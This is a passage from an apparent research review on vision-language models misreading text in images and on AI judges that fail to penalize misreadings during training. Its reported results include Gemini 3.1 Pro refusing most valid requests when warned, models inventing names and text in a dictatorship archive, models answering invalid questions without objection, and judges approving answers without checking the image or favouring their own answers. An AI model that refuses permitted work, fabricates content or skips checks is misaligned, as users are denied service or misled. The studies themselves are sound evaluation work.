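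The pattern is clear, but it may describe rewriting without explaining it. The last layer comes just before the model outputs the first token of its answer, so two states that lead to the same word should be similar there, whatever the cause. To show causation, researchers would have to change the internal state and check whether the answer changes.

When asked about one highlighted scrambled word, Qwen3-VL-4B copied it exactly only 69.2% of the time, although it misread just 3.95% of such words when it transcribed whole pages. Part of the difference comes from trouble locating the word, since the model also failed on 3.6% of unaltered words. But the narrow question evidently didn't make it read more carefully, which is relevant to judges that check a single claim at a time, as in RLAIF-V.

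### Signs with extra letters

Models behave the same way with photographs of signs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed "MOTEL" on one sign to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" on another to "PULLa", but models still gave the original words. The researchers then collected 1,730 examples from existing image sets, choosing text that is hard to predict from meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare terms.

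They also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. At each layer, they calculated how probable the wrong token and the correct one would be if the model answered from that layer:

tendency to misread = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(correct token))

Layers that attended more to the part of the image containing text tended to misread less. Liu and colleagues used this pattern to design a correction that needs no training. It estimates where the text is, finds the layer that attends to it most and mixes that layer's state into the final layer's state. The correction improved scores on their own benchmark by about 4%. This supports a role for attention, but mixing in an earlier layer's state changes more than which part of the image the model attends to.

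In FaithC4, Lee and colleagues found that attention did not explain which words the model rewrote, which may seem to contradict the work on signs. But attention to the highlighted word was about a quarter lower in the group that contained nearly all the rewriting than in the group whose states had changed most, which is the direction we would expect from that work.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic books

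If expectations cause the errors, the effect should also appear in languages that models know less well. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open vision-language models with the OCR engines Tesseract and Kraken on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On the real scans, neither type was consistently better. Kraken, trained on similar books, had the lowest character error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek. Tesseract was worse than all five models in Arabic and worse than most in Greek.

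When the researchers printed text with shuffled letters, the vision-language models made many more additional errors than the engines did. At the strongest level of shuffling, the models' median character error rate rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 points in Arabic, while the engines' rose by 3 to 6 points. Reordering whole, intact words had little effect on any system, at most 1.65 points. The patterns the models rely on seem to involve the letters within a word far more than the sentence around it.

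Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that unfamiliar letter sequences could be harder for these models to recognize, so they compared how probable each token was with and without the image. A word produced from language alone should be nearly as probable without the image. For olmOCR-2-7B in Greek, wrong but fluent words depended less on the image than confused characters did, as the expectation account predicts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they depended on it more. A fluent error isn't proof of rewriting, because a real word in the wrong place can come from something on the page.

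They also tried M3ID, a method that favors tokens that the image makes more likely, which should help wherever language expectations cause the errors. It lowered the error rates of two Qwen models in Greek by 1 to 2 points, but raised them in Arabic by 2.9 and 7.8 points. Expectations explain many of these misreadings, but the mixed results suggest that they aren't the only cause.

### Real mistakes in photographs

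For *ReViCo*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of signs, menus and labels with mistakes that people had made, such as "SEAL" where a shop meant "SALE", rather than altering text themselves. They added error-free images, for a total of 1,229, and asked models to find and correct the mistakes.

Two native speakers checked a sample of 200 images, half of which contained mistakes. They correctly classified 94.5% of the images as containing a mistake or not, and corrected 82 of the 100 that did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five models compared, corrected 57. The human score is approximate because only one person worked in each language.

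Newer models are considerably better at noticing that something is wrong. Across the whole set, GPT-4o flagged 48.1% of the images with mistakes, GPT-5.4 flagged 69.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 97.4%. But about a fifth of the images that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged contained no mistake, compared with almost none of those that GPT-4o flagged.

When "SEAL" appears in place of "SALE", a model may miss the mistake because it misreads the word as "SALE", or it may read "SEAL" accurately but not flag it because the word is correctly spelled. Zhang and colleagues chose mistakes that only the surrounding scene reveals. When they gave Qwen3-VL-235B an accurate human transcript in place of the image, its correction score fell slightly, from 35.1 to 31.7, so accurate text alone was not enough.

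### Invented names in the Uruguayan archive

The experiments described so far mostly used legible text. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Most of the documents are typewritten, and the microfilm scans are very noisy and contain only black and white pixels.

The vision-language models did well on character error rate, the usual measure. Qwen 3.6, set to reason before answering, had a median rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best OCR engine, and 11.86% for Tesseract. Qwen's mean rate was much higher than its median, at 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

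The median error rate is low, but some of the errors matter a great deal in an archive of human rights abuses. Models added people to lists of names, even when the lists were legible. They also replaced names and countries with different ones, mostly in readable text. Replacing one surname with another barely raises the error rate, as with a misread total on a receipt. Many readers would notice a garbled surname but have no reason to question a plausible one.

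The models also filled in areas where no text was recoverable. If a model could be prompted freely, Gardella and colleagues told it not to invent missing text and to mark anything unreadable. In one of these areas, most of the models shown in the paper wrote plausible words anyway, and the words differed between models. A model's guesses also depend on its training. Surya-OCR, for example, often transcribed unclear Spanish words as English ones.

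Qwen was instructed to preserve the spelling but did so inconsistently, correcting "avejas" and leaving "permamentes" alone. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it shows that low error rates can coexist with invented text, but not how often this happens.

### Blur, snow and shifted colors

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) measured the effect of poor images more systematically with OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions about text in images. They tested 18 systems on clean images and on versions altered by one of five effects (two kinds of blur, wavy distortion, shifted color channels and artificial snow), each at three strengths. A system's worst-case retention is its accuracy under the most damaging of these 15 conditions divided by its accuracy on clean images, so a system that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

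The average was 0.826 for documents, receipts, scene text and similar material, and 0.676 for charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine visual detail in structured images. It may also arise because context helps less with numbers.

The best system on clean images wasn't the best on damaged ones. On clean charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 78.2% of questions correctly and Gemini-3-Flash 71.5%. In their worst conditions, Qwen fell to about 49% and Gemini to about 62%. A developer who chose a judge by its score on clean charts would pick the weaker model for bad scans. Prompting three other models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on clean images but did little to help them retain accuracy in the worst conditions on charts, tables and diagrams, presumably because reasoning can't recover a digit the model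 has already misread.

OCR-Robust scores the final answer, so it can't separate misread text from faulty reasoning. It also doesn't report whether two systems that fail on the same image give the same wrong answer, which would matter most for feedback.

### Questions about text that isn't there

A model that can't read text in an image can say so instead of inventing it. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models do this when a question assumes that the text is available. Its benchmark, VeriOCRBench, has 1,600 requests that no model can properly answer as stated and 200 valid ones. Some of the invalid requests depend on blurred or covered text, and some refer to a label or stamp that isn't in the image. Others misstate a printed value, for example by saying the total on a receipt is $500 when it is $50, and then ask for a 20% tip.

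Each model answered once without a warning and once with an instruction to check first whether the image allowed an answer. The table gives the percentage of invalid requests that the model challenged, then the percentage of valid requests that it wrongly refused. In each cell, the first number is the result without the instruction and the second is the result with it.

| Model | Blurred text | Covered text | Nonexistent text | Misstated value | Valid requests refused |
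|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5 → 95.0 | 5.0 → 67.5 | 5.5 → 98.0 | 3.0 → 97.0 | 0 → 9.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0 → 98.0 | 12.5 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 98.0 | 77.0 → 97.5 | 0 → 11.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 9.5 → 99.5 | 5.0 → 99.0 | 58.5 → 99.5 | 15.0 → 99.5 | 0 → 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5 → 41.0 | 15.5 → 39.5 | 68.5 → 88.0 | 15.0 → 74.0 | 17.0 → 79.5 |

Without the instruction, these models usually went along with invalid requests. With it, most of them challenged nearly all of these requests, so poor vision can't fully explain the low initial detection rates. GPT-5 and Claude still had more trouble with covered text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most of the valid requests. A milder instruction, to check only if needed, reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrongful refusals to 19.5% and raised its overall detection of invalid requests from 61.5% to 81.3%. GPT-4o also refused fewer valid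 requests under the milder wording, but its detection fell from 81.3% to 61.3%.

The results look worse than those of Vohra and Xu, whose models usually admitted that they couldn't read tiny random codes. The form of the question probably accounts for some of the difference, because a request to calculate a tip implies that the total is known and legible, and supplies a number to work with. Gemini-3-Flash's results also show that faithful copying and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. The model made almost no additional errors on FaithC4's altered English text, but when run without thinking or a warning, it challenged fewer than one in ten questions about blurred text.

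The scores are approximate because GPT-4o did the grading, and its judgments of whether a response had challenged the request matched human labels in 85.7% of 286 cases. The grading also required an explicit challenge or correction, so a model that used the correct $50 without comment would have counted as a failure. The first numbers therefore understate how often models read the image correctly.

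### Rewriting as a source of shared misreadings

Suppose a contract gives a name as "Jonh" and the student transcribes it as "John". If the judge also changes the spelling, it will almost certainly write "John" too, because both models have learned the same common spelling. Two models that misread a random code have no common spelling to fall back on, so their errors vary more. Invented text also seems to vary more, since different models filled the same gap on the Uruguayan page with different words. A judge could still accept the student's invention as plausible, but that would be a failure to penalize it (m in the earlier formula) rather than a shared misreading (c).

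FaithC4 allows a rough estimate of c for rewritten words. The models restored between 0% and about 5% of scrambled words. If models rewrote words independently of one another, a judge would also rewrite a word that a student had rewritten at most about 5% of the time. The true overlap is probably higher, because some words are easier to restore than others. In the test of Qwen3-VL-4B, every restored word had seven letters or fewer, and other models may well restore the same short words. Lee and colleagues report a rate for each model but not how often two models restore the same word. Ordinary typing errors may also be easier to restore than FaithC4's scrambled words, which would increase the overlap further.

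A prompt may help more than the earlier formula suggested. When Lee and colleagues told two Qwen models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing, the additional errors on altered text fell by roughly 30% to 50%, although one model's error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. The instruction changed what the models wrote for legible words, so a prompt could reduce c for rewriting, but not for a digit that disappeared when the image was resized.

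These experiments test how models read text, not how they score another model's transcript. A judge also sees the student's answer, which could affect how it reads the page. Seeing "John" in the transcript might lead the judge to check the name on the page again, or it might make "John" seem even more likely. The closest test is the misstated values in VeriOCRBench, which GPT-5 objected to 3% of the time without a warning and 97% of the time with one. To test judges directly, researchers would have to show them a page and a transcript with a known error, and count how often they mark the transcript down.

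## Planted-error tests of judges

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four judges penalized errors planted in correct answers to questions about images. With plain instructions, the judges gave the wrong version the same score as the correct one for 32% to 44% of the errors. When they saw the two versions side by side, they failed to prefer the correct one in 13% to 23% of cases.

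These rates directly measure how often judges fail to penalize errors, but they cover all kinds of errors about images, such as the color of a car or the mood of a poem. Only about a sixth of the errors resemble misreadings.

### How FOCUS was built

Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, FOCUS, from 600 questions with images in seven existing collections, one of which consists of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions and people reviewed the answers. The researchers then gave the model the image, the question, the correct answer and instructions for adding one of 18 types of error. The model returned an altered answer and a short description of the change.

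In one question, a billboard announces a city's plan to increase the number of people who walk or cycle to work by 25%. The altered answer gives 20% and adjusts every later step to match, so that 76,000 commuters remain instead of 75,000. The arithmetic is correct, as in GPT-4o's answer about the toy shotguns, so a judge can find the mistake only by checking the billboard.

Human reviewers, including the researchers, compared every altered answer with the original in an interface that highlighted the changed words. They kept subtle errors that deserved a lower score, rejected obvious or nonsensical ones, and grouped separately the edits that deserved no penalty, such as paraphrases. This left 1,253 errors and 473 harmless edits.

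### Single scores, comparisons and reference answers

The table shows the percentage of errors that each judge did not penalize. "Criteria" means the judge gave separate verdicts on qualities such as trustworthiness and completeness.

| Judge | Single score, plain | Single score, criteria | Comparison, plain | Comparison, criteria | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
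| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 21.8 |

Every judge did better when it compared two answers and could see where they differed than when it scored one answer alone. The instructions don't explain the improvement. Under the plain prompt for single scores, the judge had to check the answer against the image and watch for invented details, while the plain prompt for comparisons mentioned accuracy only in a list with depth and creativity. Adding a general description of poor, fair and excellent answers made single scoring slightly worse for all four judges.

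The judges gave 15% to 22% of the wrong answers a perfect score even when they had a reference answer that differed only in the planted error. Comparing the two answers doesn't require reading the image, so these failures almost entirely reflect m, the chance that a judge lets a misreading pass without making the same mistake itself. When the researchers replaced the reference with a paraphrase, the rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen.

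A miss means something different in each column. For single scores, which run from 1 to 5, a miss is a score that stays the same after the error is planted. For comparisons, the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and a miss is any verdict other than choosing the correct answer alone. With a reference, only a perfect score for the wrong answer counts as a miss, so a judge that takes off a point for style is counted as catching the error.

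### Judges also react to harmless edits

The 473 harmless edits show how much a judge's score changes when an edit adds no error. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score changed.

| Judge | Plain: errors | Plain: harmless edits | Criteria: errors | Criteria: harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
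| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 57.5 |

Claude's plain score changed for 58% of the errors, but also for 57% of the harmless edits, so much of what looks like detection may be noise or a reaction to any change in wording. The apparent benefit of separate criteria is also doubtful. For GPT-5.4, they increased the share of errors that led to a score change by 16 percentage points, but increased the share of harmless edits that did so by 19. Khan and colleagues count a change on any relevant criterion, so scoring several criteria gives more chances for a change than giving one score.

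The judges may be better than this table suggests. The table counts score changes in either direction, but real errors may mostly lower the score while harmless edits raise it as often as they lower it. In that case, the average score would still separate right answers from wrong ones. However, the table would also count an error as caught if it raised the score, so the published miss rates could be too low.

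Comparisons have a similar problem. The judges could declare a tie, but in plain comparisons harmless edits left their verdicts unaffected in only 13% to 18% of pairs. If the researchers counted these verdicts as they did for errors, the judges chose the original over a harmlessly edited version in 82% to 87% of cases. They chose it over a version with a real error in 77% to 87%. The edited text may read less naturally or be slightly vaguer, in ways that people didn't think worth a penalty. Two answers that a student writes freely would not differ in this way, so comparison could have a smaller advantage in training than in FOCUS.

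### Numbers, charts and signs

Three of the 18 types come close to misreading:

- Numerical errors (86 cases) replace a count, percentage, date or measurement with another plausible value, as on the billboard.
- Misread charts and text (62 cases) misinterpret tables, graphs, labels or maps. In one, a departure board lists the 10:45 train to Washington as canceled. The altered answer takes the status from another row and tells the passenger to wait for a train delayed by 45 minutes.
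- Contradicted visible facts (60 cases) deny something plain to see. The short example is a STOP sign reported as GO. In a longer one, the answer gives a man traveling to Chicago the track and departure time of the train to Miami, then correctly calculates how many minutes he has left.

Khan and colleagues report results by broad category, not for each type, so the overall rates give almost no indication of how many of these 208 errors the judges missed. GPT-5.4 left about 550 of the 1,253 errors unpenalized under plain scoring, which is possible whether it missed all 208 or none. All three types belong to the visual reasoning category. Two other categories were the hardest for single scoring, errors in visible objects and their attributes and errors in the meaning or cultural context of a scene. Judges may therefore catch wrong numbers more often than average, although the visual reasoning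 category also includes errors about causes and the order of events.

The other half of FOCUS is a closer test of rewriting. The judge receives a written request and a generated picture in which the researchers planted errors. One request asks for the word "Breathe" written on a foggy window, and the altered picture has "Braethe". Another altered picture has "RESERVEB" painted on a parking space. To catch these errors, the judge has to read the misspelled text as it appears, even though the request includes the expected word. Models in the FaithC4 experiment sometimes restored the normal spelling in this situation.

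Across all 1,844 errors in pictures, the judges missed 46% to 55% with plain single scores and 32% to 36% with plain comparisons. Errors in rendered text were particularly hard to catch when the judge had a correct picture as a reference, which surprised the researchers. But only 70 of the 332 text errors are misspellings or swapped characters. The rest include missing words, wrong labels on diagrams and signs without a board behind them.

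### Errors that judges notice but don't penalize

Each judge in FOCUS gives a score and explains its verdict. Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether the Gemini judge's explanations identified a mistake. Some did, even though the score hadn't changed. This happened more with single scores than with comparisons, but counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly. The check accepted any mistake the judge mentioned, so some of the mistakes counted may not have been the planted ones.

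A five-point scale could account for part of this. If a long answer is right except for one number, the error may be too small to lower a judge's score from 5 to 4. That score is defensible as an overall rating, but in training it gives the student the same reward with or without the error. Scoring each claim separately, as in RLAIF-V, avoids this problem.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. The researchers reran the versions with criteria and detailed guidance at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For text answers, more effort improved single scoring but generally made comparisons worse. For pictures, medium effort gave the best single scores. The researchers couldn't see the models' reasoning and don't explain these results. Since the main results all come from the highest setting available, they may slightly understate how well these judges can compare answers.

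### Naming the failure in VIABLE

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can identify what is wrong with an answer, which scoring tests don't show. It did this for systems that describe the surroundings to blind and partially sighted people, who often can't check the answers themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted twelve types of failure in correct answers about videos of streets, rooms and hands at work. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%.

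The judge receives the images, the question, the answer and a list of the twelve failure types. It may name up to two failures, or none, and is correct if it names the planted one. In a separate test, the judge sees the correct answer and an altered one in both orders and picks the better one each time. The table gives percentages for the seven judges.

| Judge | Names the planted failure | Chooses the correct answer in both orders | Chooses the same position in both orders |
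|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9 | 50.2 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 23.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6 | 32.0 | 40.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9 | 22.7 | 62.7 |

Naming the type of error is harder than lowering a score. Suppose an answer gives the number on a bus as 15 when it is 12. A judge may notice the mistake but classify it as a wrong quantity, when the answer key lists it as misread text. The judge would fail this test but could still give the answer a low score. So the 52.6% for GPT-5.4 doesn't mean the model overlooked the other 47.4%.

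The figures can also overstate a judge's ability. Picking two of the twelve types at random would succeed 16.7% of the time, so Qwen3-VL-8B is only 8 points above guessing and Kimi-VL-A3B is slightly below it. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 named at least one in 78.9% of cases but both in only 20.6%. A judge could therefore miss a misread number because it has found another fault.

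One of the twelve types, "OCR / Detail Miss", covers misread text and overlooked small visual details. Zhao and colleagues single out three other types as hard even for GPT-5.4 and Claude: leaving out important evidence, contradicting oneself, and giving a definite answer when the image is blurred or ambiguous. The last type is relevant to invented text because a judge that rarely objects to a confident answer about a blurred scene probably won't object to a plausible tax amount invented where a coffee stain hides the real one, though VIABLE's cases cover scenes of all kinds.

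The comparison test is closer to how developers make preference pairs, and the smaller models do badly on it. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the second answer in both orders for half of the pairs. If a developer showed it each pair once, in random order, choosing by position would reverse at least 26% of the labels. These random reversals would do less harm than a misreading that the judge repeats.

GPT-5.4 also looks worse here than in FOCUS. It failed to choose the correct answer consistently in 34.6% of pairs, compared with 15.7% in FOCUS's plain comparisons. The materials differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the gap suggests that neither number is a general property of the judge.

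Zhao and colleagues ran the naming test three times on part of their data. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same verdict every time in 87.6% of cases, despite its low accuracy, so a majority vote over repeated runs would change little. Training it on 10,000 labeled examples also helped little, raising its accuracy on the indoor videos from 23.65% to 23.90%. The researchers concluded that a lack of labeled examples probably wasn't the main problem and built VIA-Judge-Agent, which gives the judge extra vision tools. They also cite VL-RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of 1,250 comparisons, as evidence that judges often fail at visual perception.

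### Judges that approve answers without the image

A judge can miss a wrong number because it checks the reasoning without looking at the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested for this with 26 models, some of them run both with and without extended reasoning. Each model scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the right image, then scored the same answer with the image replaced by a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. A judge that relies on the image should lower its score, since nothing now supports the answer.

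The researchers measure the fall as a share of the largest possible fall:

sensitivity = average of (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

Answers that already scored 1 don't count, and a rise in score counts as zero. A judge that lowers a 9 to a 7 has a sensitivity of 2/8, or 0.25, for that answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
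| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |
| Average of all judges and settings | 0.287 | 0.516 |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Pro would lower a score of 9 to about 1.7 when the image was black, while GPT-5.1 would lower it only to about 7.5. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, did worse than the average judge on both tests.

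Some examples involve numbers that appear only in the image. One question requires a calculation from those numbers, and a judge that saw only a black rectangle still approved the answer because the calculation and reasoning looked right. In another example, the answer adds up items from a 1970s financial report, which the researchers replaced with a photograph of elephants. The judge noticed that the photograph was unrelated but decided that this didn't affect the task, and checked only whether the answer was consistent with itself. A judge working this way would accept the toy-shotgun answer of $43.06, whatever the price on the listing.

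The test doesn't prove that the same judges ignore an image when they have the right one. The answers contain no planted error, and a judge shown a black rectangle may assume that the file failed to load and give the answer the benefit of the doubt. When the researchers allowed GPT-5 mini to reply that it couldn't evaluate the answer, it did so for only 8.8% of the black images and 4.0% of the unrelated ones.

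A more detailed prompt, which made GPT-5 mini inspect the question, the image and the answer separately before scoring, helped more. Sensitivity rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated ones, but scores became slightly less stable under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a rotated image or a redundant caption. Part of m evidently comes from judges that could check the image but don't, and a developer can reduce that part by changing the prompt.

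### Planted errors and shared misreadings

A model generally needs the correct answer to plant an error, and the people who check the error have to be able to see that it is wrong. These tests therefore largely exclude the images that student and judge are most likely to misread in the same way. If a digit is too blurred to tell whether it is a 6 or an 8, nobody can confirm that an answer with a 6 is an error.

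In FOCUS, for example, Gemini wrote the correct answers from the same images that it later saw as a judge, so it could evidently read most of what it needed. It still failed to penalize 32.3% of the errors under plain scoring. These failures must come mainly from m and very little from c, the chance that the judge shares the misreading. Gemini also wrote the altered answers, so it may have an advantage in recognizing which of two texts it wrote freely and which it edited on instruction.

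The planted errors also differ from misreadings. Gemini followed instructions to choose a plausible alternative, which did not have to look like the original. GO is plausible on a road sign, but models are unlikely to misread STOP as GO, and a judge that reads the sign will disagree with the answer. A student's misreading, such as "John" for "Jonh" on a contract, often looks likely to the judge too. The text errors in FOCUS's generated pictures reproduce this situation better than the errors in its written answers do.

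Real errors would therefore go unpenalized more often than FOCUS suggests. Suppose Gemini's rates in FOCUS are good estimates of m, and that it shares 30% of a student's misreadings (an invented figure). With plain single scores, the unpenalized share of misreadings would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.323, or 53%. With comparisons, it would be 39%. Switching from scores to comparisons cuts the misses in FOCUS by more than half, but in this example it would cut them by only about a quarter.

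There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The researchers looked for subtle errors and discarded obvious ones, while a student's misreading may produce a garbled word or a total that doesn't add up. They also planted each error in an otherwise excellent answer, where a judge could easily forgive a single flaw. The researchers chose how many errors of each type to include, so the overall rates don't reflect how often students make each type.

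VIABLE has one test without planted errors, in which the judge compares its own answer with the correct answer from the dataset. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 94.2% of pairs, although it usually recognized the correct answer when the alternative contained a planted failure. A model that misreads something is likely to find its own misreading convincing, and a model that judges itself, as in one version of RLAIF-V, would face this choice constantly. But VIABLE doesn't report how many of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong. Some may have been better than the dataset's, and models also tend to favor their own style.

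A different design could measure c and m separately. Researchers would collect a student's real misreadings of images whose original text they have, such as a receipt printed from a file and then photographed. They would first have the judge transcribe the total without seeing any answer, then have it score the student's answer. If the judge transcribes 28.86, it shares the student's misreading. If it correctly transcribes 28.88 but still gives the answer of 28.86 full marks, the fault is in its scoring, and a better prompt or a comparison might fix it.

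## Judges compared with human ratings and known answers

Vision-language models seem to check a transcript better when they first read the page themselves than when they grade the transcript directly. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,000 PDF pages. Reading first came closer to human grades with all three models tested. The transcripts contained errors that a model had made unprompted, so the test avoids the main weakness of planted errors.

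The pages came from textbooks, academic papers, e-books and similar sources, mostly in Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-VL-72B transcribed them, and human raters gave each transcript one of four grades. GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2-VL-72B were then each used to check the transcripts in two ways. As a judge, the model received the page and the transcript and returned a score from 0 to 1, with no explanation. In the transcribe-and-compare check, the model wrote its own transcript of the page, and a formula measured how much it differed from the graded one.

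The table gives F1 scores for the judge and then for the check. The F1 score for each grade combines the share of pages given the grade that deserved it and the share of pages deserving the grade that received it. A perfect score is 100. The page counts come from *OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025), which describes the same dataset.

| Human grade | Pages | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
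| Flawless | 507 | 72.1 → 57.3 | 70.1 → 70.9 | 72.3 → 66.1 |
| Minor errors | 305 | 18.4 → 40.2 | 19.8 → 39.6 | 23.0 → 40.1 |
| Noticeable errors or missing text | 84 | 21.5 → 38.7 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 11.4 → 28.5 |
| Mostly wrong | 104 | 48.2 → 65.4 | 54.7 → 67.4 | 52.8 → 69.6 |
| Overall | 1,000 | 40.0 → 48.0 | 36.1 → 51.3 | 39.8 → 51.0 |

The judges identified flawless pages about as well as the check did, or better, but a judge can score high in this row while approving nearly every page. About half the pages were flawless, so a judge that called every page flawless would score 67.3. GPT-4o's 72.1 is what a judge would get by giving the top grade to all 507 flawless pages and to 392 of the other 493, though the real split may have been different.

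On pages with minor errors, the judges scored between 18 and 23, while grades assigned at random in the right proportions would score about 30. This row matters most for training because it includes transcripts whose only mistake is one misread price.

### How far to trust the F1 scores

The average improvement is 11.5 points, not 15.2 as Zhang and colleagues report. The 15.2 is the gain for Qwen2-VL-7B, the largest of the three. The GPT-4o column also has a small inconsistency. Its overall score is given as 48.0, but the four rows above it average 50.4. The other five overall scores match the plain average of their rows.

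A plain average gives the 84 pages with noticeable errors as much weight as the 507 flawless ones. Weighting each row by its number of pages shrinks the check's advantage to about 2 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 5 for Qwen2-VL-72B. The check would still help a developer a lot in finding flawed transcripts, but it would help less with sorting typical pages than the published totals suggest.

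The choice of cut-offs could also favor the check. The judge's prompt specified which scores went with which grade, whereas someone had to decide how much textual difference counted as a minor error. An appendix to *Consensus Entropy* reports the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on cut-offs. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The check had an AUC of about 0.92 and the judges 0.77 to 0.80, which suggests that the check's advantage is real.

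The cause of the advantage is less clear. The judge had to return only a number, while the check made the same model write out the entire page. Some of the advantage may come from going through the text line by line. If so, a judge told to list discrepancies before scoring might do as well.

The human grades have limits too. According to *OCR-Quality*, a single annotator gave each score, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The grades also cover much more than misread characters. A "minor" error might be a missing space, and a "noticeable" error might be a garbled formula or a skipped paragraph.

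Only one of the published examples sounds like the misread total on a receipt. Zhang and colleagues describe an English page whose transcript looks readable at first but has critical errors in its financial figures. The judge gave it 0.0, and the check rated it almost as low. But *OCR-Quality* seems to describe the same page as a severe failure, with extensive misrecognition and missing content that any judge should notice.

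*OCR-Quality* reports some of the same F1 scores, but it isn't independent support because it copies them from the earlier *Consensus Entropy*. Yulong Zhang wrote *OCR-Quality* and is the first author of *Consensus Entropy*. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026. GPT-4o and the Qwen2-VL models date from 2024, and newer judges may well be better at noticing a few errors on a page.

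### The transcribe-and-compare check on one line of a receipt

For ordinary text, the check rests on edit distance:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose a receipt contains the line "2 x lamp 28.88". The table shows four possible outcomes when a second model transcribes it for comparison.

| Student writes | Checking model writes | Edit distance | Similarity | Effect |
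|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x lamp 28.86 | 2 x lamp 28.88 | 1 | 0.93 | Penalizes a misreading |
| 2 x lamp 28.86 | 2 x lamp 28.86 | 0 | 1.00 | Passes a shared misreading |
| 2 x lamp 28.88 | 2 x lamp 28.86 | 1 | 0.93 | Penalizes a correct reading |
| 2 x lamp 28.88 | 2 lamps $28.88 | 4 | 0.71 | Penalizes different wording |

In the first row, the checking model only has to read the price, because the formula finds any difference. The check therefore removes most of m, the errors that a judge lets pass but does not make itself, and the unpenalized share falls toward c.

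In a long text, a small error barely changes the similarity score. One wrong digit in a price on a 400-character receipt lowers the similarity only to 0.9975, so a developer who accepts anything above 0.99 will accept the wrong price. Comparing the prices separately would solve this, if the program can find them in both transcripts.

The third row shows that the check can penalize correct readings. Judges can too, but the rate is easier to calculate for the check. Suppose a student and a checking model each misread 50 of 1,000 prices, and 15 of those misreadings are the same. If the rest fall on different prices, the two texts disagree on 70 prices. The student is right on 35 of them, so half of the penalties fall on correct readings. The check therefore works best when the checking model reads considerably better than the student.

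Differences in wording made matching answers look like disagreements. On OCRBench, a benchmark of questions about text in images, other models answered a question about a total with "11.90", while GPT-4o put the number in a full sentence. Zhang and colleagues had to remove such extra wording before agreement became a good guide to accuracy. The same problem may explain why the check with GPT-4o did badly on flawless pages, since the two Qwen2-VL models probably format a page more like the Qwen2.5-VL model that wrote the transcripts than GPT-4o does.

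The name "consensus entropy" comes from a further step that converts the similarities into an entropy, which is supposed to be low when the models agree. The published formula doesn't seem to do this. In the paper's example, three transcripts of the word "Invoice" have similarities to the first transcript of 1, 0.86 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1.096. Three identical transcripts would give 1.099, so perfect agreement would score slightly worse. The researchers presumably used something closer to plain edit distance when comparing two transcripts.

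### Do two models make the same mistake?

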